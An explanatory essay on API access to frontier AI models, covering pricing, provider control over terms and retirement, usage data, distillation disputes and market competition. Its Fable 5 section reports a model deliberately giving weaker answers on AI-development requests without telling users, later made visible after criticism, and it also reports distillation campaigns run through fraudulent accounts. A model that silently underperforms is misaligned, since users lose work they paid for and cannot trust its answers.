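# Does API access to frontier AI models spread capability or create dependence?

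## What does a customer of a frontier model API get, and what does the provider keep?

An application programming interface (API) lets one piece of software send requests to another and get answers back. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies use APIs to sell access to their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The model stays on computers that the provider owns or rents, and the customer never receives a copy. The customer's software sends the model text or images over the internet and gets an answer back. The provider charges for the amount processed, an arrangement usually called metered access.

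People disagree about how API access affects the distribution of power. A startup with two employees can build its product on the same model that a large bank uses, without a research laboratory or a data centre. But the provider can change the model's price, retire it or stop serving the startup, and providers have cut off customers who competed with them. Some lawyers now ask whether competition law, or a new statute, should require providers to supply access. Much of that argument depends on what the customer has bought.

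### One request and its bill

Suppose a small company sells contract-review software to law firms. A lawyer uploads a contract of 30,000 words and asks for a memo on its risks. The software adds 3,000 words of standing instructions and sends everything to the provider. Anthropic's sample request for developers includes the exact name of the model, a limit on the answer's length, the text itself, and a secret key that identifies the paying account. The provider's computers check the key, run the text through the model, and return the answer along with counts of the input and output tokens.

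Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and they are also the unit of billing. One token comes to about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, by the rough estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*. The 33,000 words going in are therefore some 44,000 tokens, and a memo of 1,500 words coming back is about 2,000. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally available model for technical work, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The bill is:

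- Input: 44,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.352
- Output: 2,000 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.080
- Total: $0.432

At 10,000 contracts a month, the company pays $4,320. A real bill would be somewhat higher, because any reasoning the model writes before its answer also counts as output. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cost $10 and $50, so the same memo would have cost 54 cents. The company had no part in the decision that cut its costs by a fifth.

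If the lawyer asks a follow-up question, the software has to send the whole contract again. Anthropic's *Messages examples* describes the API as stateless, meaning that the customer resends the full conversation every time. For a surcharge, Anthropic will store a text for a few minutes or an hour and then charge only $0.20 per million tokens to reread it, which cuts the cost of resending the contract from 35 cents to under one cent. Statelessness also means that the customer has the history of each conversation in its own records and can take it to another supplier.

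### What each side ends up with

The customer gets the model's answers and, under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, owns them. Anthropic may not train models on these outputs, and the customer may build them into products for its own users. The customer may not resell the service without approval, train a competing model, or use the service "to build a competing product or service". Read literally, that last phrase prohibits every rival coding assistant that runs on Claude, because Anthropic sells one too, yet Anthropic has sold to companies that make them.

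The customer can also adjust some settings. It can cap the length of an answer, as Anthropic's *Create a Message* reference explains, and choose among five levels of reasoning effort for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. These settings affect a single answer and don't change the model.

In fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples of the work it wants, and the provider trains the model further on them to produce a private variant. The variant stays on the provider's computers, and the provider decides how long to offer the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing variants will work only until OpenAI retires the model they are based on, after which customers will still have their examples but not the variants.

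Most importantly, the provider keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, since replaced by a newer version, gave the customer "only a limited right to use the Services".

The provider also controls the price. Anthropic can change its published rates, and almost any other term, on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required 14 days' notice for a price change. Both companies limit usage, and Anthropic sorts customers into tiers that determine how many requests they can make.

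The provider also chooses which versions of the model exist. This matters because a developer tests its instructions against one version and cannot assume that the next will respond in the same way. Requests to a retired Claude model fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its *Model deprecations* page, but in 2025, in *Model Deprecations*, it promised at least six months, subject to a footnote. The provider can therefore change the notice period too. OpenAI currently gives six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and sometimes two weeks for previews, and it may move faster for safety or compliance reasons. The version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 shuts down sixteen months later, on 11 December 2026.

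For its Fable models, Anthropic retains data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, with exceptions for some eligible customers. It also screens requests and routes many that touch on biology or cybersecurity to a less capable model. Customers with legitimate work in those fields have to apply for adjusted safeguards. Two customers who pay the same price can therefore get different capability, depending on who they are and what they ask.

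Finally, the provider can end the service. Anthropic may terminate a customer's contract without giving a reason on 30 days' notice, half of what it gives all customers before retiring a version of Claude. It may suspend access sooner if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken its rules, the service is under attack, the law forbids supply, or supply would become materially more expensive. It accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. For other breaches, its liability is generally capped at the previous twelve months' fees, which for the contract-review company is $51,840, and does not cover the cost of buying a substitute.

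These powers depend partly on how the contract is written. OpenAI's 2025 agreement tied termination to specific grounds, among them a serious breach that the other side failed to fix, insolvency, and, for OpenAI, an infringement claim against the service that it could not practicably resolve another way. The customer could also leave if an update materially reduced what the service did. OpenAI agreed to make reasonable efforts to keep suspensions for security emergencies narrow. Large customers can negotiate their own terms. But whatever the terms, the customer has only a key to a model that the provider holds.

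### Clouds and downloads

A customer can also buy the same model through a cloud company, a firm such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that rents out computing power. Anthropic's August rate card, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), gives Fable 5.1 the same list price direct as through each of those three companies. Processing within a chosen region adds 10 per cent where the cloud company offers it. The attraction is convenience, because a firm that already rents computers from Amazon can pay for the model on its existing bill.

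Customers can buy access to Anthropic's models through a cloud company under two arrangements that look alike from outside. Either the cloud company runs the model and bills the customer, or Anthropic runs the model and the cloud company only handles the billing. The retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* apply only to the platforms that Anthropic operates, so customers of the other platforms have to check separately when a model version will be retired. Customers don't receive the weights under either arrangement.

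*AI Neutrality*, a policy paper from Vanderbilt University (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), divides the market into closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, and open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models are among the best-known open ones. OpenAI has also published an open-weight model.

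| | Direct API | Through a cloud company | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The developer | The cloud company or the developer | The customer, on its own or rented computers |
| What the customer pays for | Tokens | Tokens, on the cloud bill | Computers and the staff to run them |
| What the customer can alter | Settings, sometimes a fine-tuned variant | Much the same | The weights themselves, within the licence |
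| Who can retire a version | The developer | The developer or the cloud company | Nobody else, once the customer has a copy |

A customer that downloads a model still faces some constraints. Ramzanali and Rajan note that many popular open-weight models, including Llama, require heavy users to sign a licence, and a developer could in theory use licence terms to favour some customers over others. The customer also needs powerful computers, and if it rents them, it no longer depends on the model developer but does depend on a cloud company.

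### Four layers of supply

The contract-review company is at the top of what Ramzanali and Rajan describe as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that runs on OpenAI's GPT models, which OpenAI trained largely on Nvidia's chips in Microsoft's data centres. A firm that builds an application on a model bought from another company is called a downstream developer.

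Stucke and Ezrachi write in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that in a competitive market, each layer of the supply chain would have several rivals and no firm would operate on more than one layer. The AI industry is far from meeting this demanding standard. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out computing, offer models and control important applications. OpenAI and Anthropic sell both models and applications. Because of this vertical integration, a downstream developer may be buying its main input from a competitor. Ownership also crosses layers. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested billions in OpenAI, and both of them, along with Amazon and Google, have invested billions in Anthropic.

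Model providers depend on suppliers of their own. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend a customer if a vendor has suspended Anthropic. A failure at one of those suppliers can therefore disrupt the contract-review company without any decision by its provider, and the contract leaves the company to bear the loss.

### Diffusion and dependence

"Spreading capability" can mean spreading the ability to apply a model to one's own tasks (diffusion of use) or the ability to build, alter and run comparable models (diffusion of production). The law firms that now get a risk memo for 43 cents are an example of diffusion of use, because they can apply a model but have not learned to build one.

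Dependence is reliance on a supply that someone else can reprice, change or withdraw and that is hard to replace. Anthropic's right to end the contract on 30 days' notice lets it withdraw the supply, but does not show that the supply is hard to replace. A company that can switch providers over a weekend relies on its current one but is not dependent on it.

Use and dependence can rise together, often because of the same events. As the memos improve, the company runs more contracts through the model, employs fewer people who could do the work by hand, and writes more instructions and tests around one version. The company can then do more, but a cut-off would also do more damage. Use or dependence can also rise alone. Use spreads with little dependence where several models do a job equally well, and a price increase can worsen a customer's difficulties without adding to what it can do. API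 access can therefore both spread capability and create dependence, and four tests help to assess how much of each a particular customer gets.

1. **What can the customer do with the access?** The contract-review company can sell a product that it could not have built alone. It may not train a rival model on the answers.
2. **What can it still do if the service stops?** It keeps its past memos, its instructions and its records of every conversation. It cannot produce the next memo, and any fine-tuned variant is gone.
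3. **Who can change the terms?** For a small customer on standard terms, the provider can change them alone, usually with a few weeks' notice. The customer's remedy is to leave.
4. **How fast can it find a substitute?** No contract answers this one. It depends on how good the other models are at reviewing contracts, whether their owners will sell to the company, and how long it takes to rewrite and retest the software. If that takes a weekend, a 30-day notice is a nuisance. If it takes six months, the company will have nothing to sell for five of them.

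## Does paid access spread only the use of models, or also the ability to build them?

The contract-review company can sell risk memos to law firms, but its contract forbids it to train a competing model on them. If most customers face the same restriction, paid access spreads the use of AI but leaves building it to a handful of companies, which is roughly what has happened. But the statistics on use are weaker evidence than they seem, and a customer can learn more about building models from a rented one than its provider would like.

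### Who uses generative AI

The widest count is Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates that 17.8 per cent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft takes anonymised records of activity on its own platforms and scales them up to each country's population, correcting for people who use other devices or have no internet. *微软报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the figure for the second quarter at 18.8 per cent.

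| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes a widening divide, with adoption in early 2026 growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South, measured in percentage points. Relative to their starting levels, however, the two regions have grown at almost the same pace since the first half of 2025, by 26 per cent in the North and 24 per cent in the South.

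A country can evidently lead in building AI models without leading in their use. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranked 21st for use in the first quarter, at 31.3 per cent. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 70.1 per cent, followed by Singapore at 63.4 per cent.

These are mostly counts of people who open a chatbot. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains that they cover selected websites and apps and leave out AI built into other software. The total therefore includes a student who asks the free version of ChatGPT about photosynthesis but not a lawyer who reads a memo from the contract-review company. This makes the best-known measure of AI adoption a poor measure of paid API access. Its data are also sparse where adoption is lowest. Microsoft substitutes a regional average where it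 lacks data, so several Sub-Saharan countries have identical values in Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

For its Economic Index, Anthropic classifies a sample of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, by what people ask the model to do. The index therefore covers only Anthropic's customers. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found that differences in income per head explain much of the difference in use between countries. Within the United States, use was evening out so quickly that the states could reach equal use per head in two to five years. In a brief on India, Anthropic reported that the country accounted for 5.8 per cent of all use, second only to the United States. Use per head is still low there because India has more than a sixth of the world's people.

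The index first covered business use of the API in September 2025, when Anthropic described early adoption as concentrated in a few places and tasks. The June 2026 edition separates monthly API data from conversation data (Anthropic, 2026).

Surveys are more useful than chat logs for measuring AI use by occupation. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey of American workers about the tasks for which they use generative AI. It calls adoption "widespread but shallow" because workers in many occupations use AI, but within most occupations and tasks fewer than half do. Economists often rate jobs by how much of the work AI could in principle do, but these ratings explain only some of the variation in who adopts it. Adoption differs a lot even among people who do very similar work and can presumably buy the same products.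 Bick and colleagues also warn that measures based on chat logs tend to classify conversations under generic activities that many occupations share, which is a reason to read Anthropic's index with care.

The evidence is weakest on firm size. OpenAI sorts its API customers by token use, not headcount. *The state of enterprise AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that more than 9,000 organisations had each processed over 10 billion tokens by late 2025, and nearly 200 had passed one trillion. The contract-review company uses about 460 million tokens a month to review 10,000 contracts, so it would reach 10 billion in 22 months and a trillion in about 180 years. But an organisation with very few employees can use a trillion tokens, so these figures don't show whether small firms are getting their share.

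### What companies spend on it

Secondary accounts sometimes give $37 billion as the amount that companies spent on AI APIs in 2025. The figure comes from Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, and it covers much more than APIs:

- Applications: $19 billion
- Model APIs: $12.5 billion
- Infrastructure for training and adapting models: $4 billion
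- Tools for storing, retrieving and coordinating data: $1.5 billion

APIs therefore took about a third of the total. Tully and colleagues estimated the $12.5 billion from a survey of about 500 American decision-makers and their own model of the market. Their total leaves out chips, what cloud companies earn from running models, and AI features inside existing software. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which its report ranks first among API providers with 40 per cent of spending, so the report's division of spending into categories is probably more trustworthy than its ranking of providers.

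The same report's most encouraging finding about small firms is that startups took 63 per cent of revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36 per cent a year earlier. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reached $200 million in revenue before it hired anyone to sell to large companies. It let programmers use new models from outside suppliers as soon as they came out, and it took customers from Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, a rival with a head start. A new company could hardly have done this if it had needed to train a frontier model first.

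Yet companies are building less of their AI themselves. They built 47 per cent of their AI systems in-house in 2024 and bought the rest, but in 2025 they built 24 per cent. Most of that in-house work was presumably software around somebody else's model, so the figures don't show a decline in model training, which few companies ever attempted. Still, as access has improved, a typical large company has moved further from building its own AI systems.

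### Two price trends

The price of a given level of capability has fallen sharply. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked the price of using models that match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. The price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop. Part of the reason is that companies train small models on the outputs of their own large ones and sell the small ones cheaply.

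Prices for the newest models have fallen much more slowly. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at its launch in March 2023. Anthropic charged $10 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, as Silicon Canals reported, and now charges $8 for Fable 5.2. This comparison mixes two companies, but a less than fourfold drop in more than three years is still clearly slower than the trend above.

Customers also pay for a model's reasoning as well as its answer, so the price of a job depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price of each token. OpenAI reported that reasoning tokens per organisation grew about 320-fold. A firm that is content with what models could do two years ago can buy it for almost nothing, while a firm that must keep up with rivals pays close to the same rate per token with each release and may buy far more tokens. Much of the economic case for access depends on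 the first kind of firm, but the second kind is more vulnerable to its provider.

### Who is left out

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. The gap between the Global North and South widens sharply in countries where income per head is below $20,000 a year. Language also matters. In Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text for training models, AI use is lower than income and internet access would predict.

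Cheaper tokens don't help people who have no internet connection, and rough arithmetic suggests that differences in connection account for about half of the relative gap in AI use between North and South. In Microsoft's figures for early 2026, 90.1 per cent of people in the North use the internet, compared with 65.7 per cent in the South. Dividing the share who use AI by the share who are online gives about 31 per cent in the North and 23 per cent in the South. These results are approximate because the percentages come from slightly different populations.

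Some people who have electricity, fast internet and money still can't buy access. Anthropic, citing national security, doesn't sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Anthropic says several Chinese laboratories have used Claude anyway, on a very large scale, to improve their own models.

### What one model can learn from another

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, training adjusts the weights of a weaker "student" model until the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word are close to those of a stronger "teacher". For example, given the text "either party may terminate on thirty days'", the teacher might assign 90 per cent to "notice", 6 per cent to "written" and the rest to other words. The student then learns that "written"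 is a plausible alternative, as well as that "notice" is the best answer.

API customers usually see only the finished text, so what people now call distillation is simpler than the original technique, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. The developer collects the stronger model's answers and trains its own model to predict them. The stronger model's weights never leave the provider's computers. The developer also has to start with a model that somebody has already trained on a vast quantity of text. Distillation therefore improves an existing model but doesn't give a customer without one the ability to build it.

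How much a student model gains from training on a stronger model's outputs depends on the student's size and on the skill. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies trends in AI, compares DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, with several smaller models, which are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on R1's outputs. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

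| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half on GPQA, where guessing alone would score 25 per cent because each question has four options. The MATH result alone would therefore overstate how much of the teacher's ability distillation had copied.

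Distillation requires a modest amount of data, which Epoch AI estimates at around 4 billion tokens for DeepSeek-R1. That many output tokens from Fable 5.2 would cost $160,000 at current prices, though Anthropic doesn't sell them for this purpose. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a laboratory come close to a stronger model's broad abilities with several times less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A severalfold saving would narrow that gap but probably not close it.

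Some abilities also transfer badly. Small distilled models tend to be worse at recalling facts, and laboratories may tune them to particular tests. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more broadly that a distilled model can match its teacher's headline score and still be worse at expressing uncertainty, protecting privacy or behaving safely, because developers seldom measure those things. The paper calls for better reporting and does not establish how large such losses usually are.

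Nathan Lambert, the researcher behind Interconnects, thinks that the benefit of training on a stronger model's answers is shrinking. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he describes those answers as a way to get a student model started in a new domain, such as research-level physics. The laboratory must then generate and filter more examples and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. As laboratories have scaled up reinforcement learning, the copied answers have come to account for less of the final result. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open research projects have had trouble updating their recipes to use it. If he is right, a provider that withholds its newest model hinders would-be builders less than one might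 expect.

### The accusations and Musk's admission

Anthropic made the largest public allegations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, which accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the laboratories mainly targeted coding, software tool use and the reasoning that lets a model carry out long tasks. Just Security reported that in the same month OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek's employees had systematically harvested outputs from OpenAI's models.

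Anthropic later claimed that operators connected with Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June through about 25,000 fake accounts (Tom's Hardware, 2026). TechRadar's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of copying Claude by asking it millions of questions* noted that Alibaba had not yet responded publicly and that nobody had independently confirmed the claim. American officials then accused Moonshot of distilling leading American models to build Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July. According to CSET's summary and translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models. The same statement argued that distillation is common in both countries, which is in tension with that denial.

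Even if Anthropic's counts are right, they are evidence of how badly the laboratories wanted Claude's answers, not of how much those answers improved the finished models. Anthropic goes well beyond the counts when it writes that the laboratories' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It also uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it has long supported. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that training on a frontier model's outputs helps but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected, a technology blog, predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories that lack a big technology company's own data. Lambert points out that Fable 5 can hardly have shaped Kimi K3, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only five weeks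 earlier.

Epoch AI's estimate, the most careful of these, falls between the two camps. Needing several times less computing is a big advantage for a company that is short of chips, but the company still has to do most of the work of building a model.

The best evidence of distillation outside China is Elon Musk's testimony in a California court on 30 April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. Questioned under oath by a lawyer for OpenAI, Musk admitted that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology to some extent, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). TechRound reports that his word was "partly", and that he said AI companies generally distil one another. People seldom make damaging admissions about their own companies in court unless they are true, so this deserves more weight than a competitor's accusation. But "partly" could mean anything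 from a small test to a large share of the training data.

xAI was not short of computers, either. Epoch AI names its Grok 3 and Grok 4 as models that were probably inefficient for their size. Distillation seems to have been a supplement to heavy spending there, as it may well be elsewhere.

The contractual ban has led knowledge to spread between companies by an indirect route. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American company Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Beijing-based Moonshot, in one stage of training its Inkling model. This was legal, whereas using outputs from GPT or Claude in the same way would break their providers' terms. If the accusations against Moonshot are true, some of what Inkling learned may have come from Claude through Kimi. In that case, the ban would mainly restrict the companies that obey it.

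### Fable 5 and help with building AI

A model can also help people build AI by writing training software, finding errors in it and suggesting experiments. None of this requires training another model on its answers. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to limit that kind of help too, at first without telling the customers affected.

Anthropic wrote in the system card (a document of safety disclosures) for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, that it had added measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" for requests aimed at developing frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which gives as examples pipelines for a model's first and largest round of training, systems that spread training over many computers, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic said it was worried that recent models could speed up their own development. It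 added that building competing models with Claude already broke its terms, and that enforcing the rule this way would avoid helping those "most willing to violate these terms".

Customers were notified when Fable 5 passed a request about biology or cybersecurity to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, but the limit on AI development was "not visible to the user". Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 would still answer requests about AI development, but less well, and that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The Next Web (2026) and a second article in Fortune (2026) instead described a silent switch to a less capable model. The wording of the system card fits the first account better.

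Researchers were furious, and with good reason. An engineer who gets a refusal can go to another supplier, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend a week on it, or drop a good idea because the test of it failed. The small share of traffic affected is little reassurance, because the measure was aimed at the few customers who work on frontier models. Other customers couldn't be sure they were never caught by mistake. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and criticized the hidden one more harshly.

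Anthropic backed down almost immediately. It apologised and told the magazine WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff". According to the blogger Velosa, Fable 5 would now visibly pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and, on the API, return a reason for the refusal.

Anthropic apologized for concealing the limit but kept it, and the company still decides, request by request, which kinds of work its best model will do for a paying customer. A limit built into the service takes effect when the customer makes a request, whereas a ban in a contract works only if the provider catches the customer afterwards. The built-in limit lets a provider sell the use of a model very widely while withholding some of its help with building another.

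### Is use enough?

One view is that it matters little to the economy whether paid access spreads the ability to build models, because most of the gains from AI should go to the many firms that apply it, just as a bakery gains from electricity without owning a power station. The software industry offers some support for this view. Programmers uploaded changes to shared code 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Microsoft's first-quarter report. In Japan the increase was 129 per cent. The number of uploads is a crude measure, since a bad change counts as much as a good one, but the growth is too large to dismiss. Microsoft also links a rise of about five percentage points in South Korean adoption in late 2025 to the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. If Microsoft is right, OpenAI's improvement reached millions of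 Koreans without any Korean company training a model.

The opposing view is that users have the capability only as long as someone supplies it, and that a firm or country can become independent only by building models itself. The Fable 5 episode supports this view, because a provider sold access and then decided that some customers should get less from it. Epoch AI raises the longer-term worry that frontier companies could keep their strongest models for themselves or selected customers, and use them to speed up their own research. Other customers would get only what the companies chose to release, and could fall further behind even as access became cheaper and more common.

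That worry is reasonable, but training models doesn't guarantee independence and may not be necessary for it. MiniMax trains its own models, yet when Anthropic released a new Claude model during the alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, by Anthropic's account. Chinese laboratories also need chips, which American export controls restrict. A firm that has never trained a model may be quite safe if several suppliers sell what it needs.

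A producer does have a model that nobody can take back. If a provider cuts off a laboratory that has distilled its model, the laboratory keeps its own model and loses only the ability to train it on further outputs. For the contract-review company, that security isn't worth the cost of training a model, and it does better to buy the cheapest good memo on the market. A hospital network or a government department that could not let its work stop might reasonably pay for that security. Neither would have to train a frontier model, because an open-weight model trained by someone else gives the same protection if it is good enough for the job.

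## How easily can customers switch to another model?

Business spending on large language models has shifted quickly between providers. Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures estimate that OpenAI's share fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 per cent and Google's from 7 to 21 per cent. A provider's power to cut customers off matters much less if they can switch easily. But a provider can lose market share without losing customers, and usage records suggest that firms switch less freely than these shares imply.

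### Who leads the market

Menlo, which found that Anthropic leads, has invested in Anthropic. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed executives at 100 very large companies for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI. They found that OpenAI leads, and put its share of spending at about 56 per cent.

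| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending, 2023 (Tully and colleagues) | 50% | 12% | 7% |
| Share of spending, 2025 (Tully and colleagues) | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| Large companies using it in production, January 2026 (Wang and colleagues) | 78% | 44% | – |
| Mid-sized and large companies using it, Yipit panel (Wang and colleagues) | about 85% | about 55% | – |

Both surveys may be right about the companies they covered. Menlo's respondents were all American, and its weighting takes account of startups' applications. Wang and colleagues left out startups that make coding tools, and coding is Anthropic's strongest market. The panel of about 1,000 companies from Yipit, a data firm, is probably the most neutral of these sources, but it counts users, not dollars. All three sources show that Anthropic was gaining.

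OpenAI's falling share doesn't mean its customers left. Menlo put OpenAI's share at 34 per cent in 2024, in a report quoted by Willison (2024). *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a Menlo estimate that API spending stood at $3.5 billion at the start of 2025. Spending for the year came to $12.5 billion. On those figures, OpenAI's API sales rose from roughly $1.2 billion to $3.4 billion while its share fell by seven points. Anthropic took nearly half of the market's growth and may have taken few existing customers from other providers.

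### The natural monopoly argument

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two could. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly. A developer pays for chips, data and researchers before it sells anything, and each answer then costs little to produce. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and running it costs $1 per million tokens. A company that sells 1,000 trillion tokens has an average cost of $2 per million. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the sales has an average cost of $11. The larger company can make a good profit charging $3, a price at which the rival would lose money.

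Other features of the market favour the leader. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code, so a company that already has one can enter a new line of business cheaply. Chips, good data and experienced researchers are scarce, and latecomers may have to pay more for them. Users' conversations can also improve a model, although Vipra and Korinek thought this a minor advantage compared with economies of scale. They write that a single producer would in principle be most efficient, because several companies would not each pay to train much the same model, but that it would have the power to overcharge. They suggest that governments may need to regulate leading developers somewhat like public utilities, and they expect intense competition among models behind the frontier.

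How much a second supplier adds to costs depends on how fast the market grows. If two companies in the example split the 1,000 trillion tokens evenly, their average cost is $3, compared with $2 for a single company. If total sales are ten times larger, the average cost is $1.20 with two companies and $1.10 with one, so a second supplier costs customers very little. A single supplier therefore keeps a large cost advantage only if training costs keep pace with demand. Vipra and Korinek cite a projection that the computing for a single model would cost more than America's GDP by 2036 if trends continued. A cost that high is a reason to think the trend will break.

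Their description of the market has nevertheless held up fairly well. Three companies took 88 per cent of enterprise spending in Menlo's 2025 figures. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, Demirer and colleagues counted ten developers of closed models, a number that did not change between April and December 2025. Seventy-five developers offered open-weight models, and the number of companies that run models for customers rose from 27 to 90 in about a year. So far the frontier looks like an oligopoly, with many more companies competing below it.

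### Are models becoming a commodity?

The opposing view is that rivals can copy a good model so quickly that nobody can charge much for one. A Google engineer argued this in a memo leaked in May 2023, warning that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat". Nagle and Yue (2025) tested the claim in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, using data from OpenRouter. They found that open models typically caught up with the best closed ones on benchmarks within three to six months, and that the delay was getting shorter.

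Yet customers did not behave as if models were interchangeable. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones and still accounted for 80 per cent of tokens and over 95 per cent of revenue. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers across the whole market could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were both cheaper and better. They extrapolate from less than 1 per cent of the market and measure quality by benchmark scores. A law firm could reasonably pay more for a model that is slightly worse at competition mathematics but much better at contracts. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that such unmeasured differences could explain the pattern, as could switching costs, trust in a brand or wariness of foreign models.

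The pattern on OpenRouter had changed by about the middle of 2026, when open-weight models processed 69.1 per cent of the tokens that could be classified as open or closed, according to the venture investor Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. But that figure overstates their share of revenue. If open models still cost about a sixth as much as closed ones, they would bring in only a little over a quarter of the revenue. Developers on OpenRouter can also switch more easily than other customers, so the rest of the market may not have followed.

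A third possibility is that the market passes from one temporary monopolist to the next, which protects customers only if they can switch to each new leader. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's share peaked at 50 per cent in early 2025, Google's rose above 40 per cent by mid-year, and xAI's grew rapidly from late August. None of the ten leading models in December existed in February. This rivalry improved models more than it lowered prices. Popular closed models almost never changed price after launch, and new versions of Claude tended to cost about the same as the old ones. Anthropic's recent price cut with Fable 5.2 is an exception.

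### What usage records show

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Most of these customers seem to have switched models but stayed with Anthropic. Use of Gemini 2.0 Flash had grown after its own launch without visibly taking customers from other models. Some of the turnover in the rankings therefore came from upgrades and new demand. But Demirer and colleagues looked at only about 20 days on either side of each launch, so they would have missed a slower migration.

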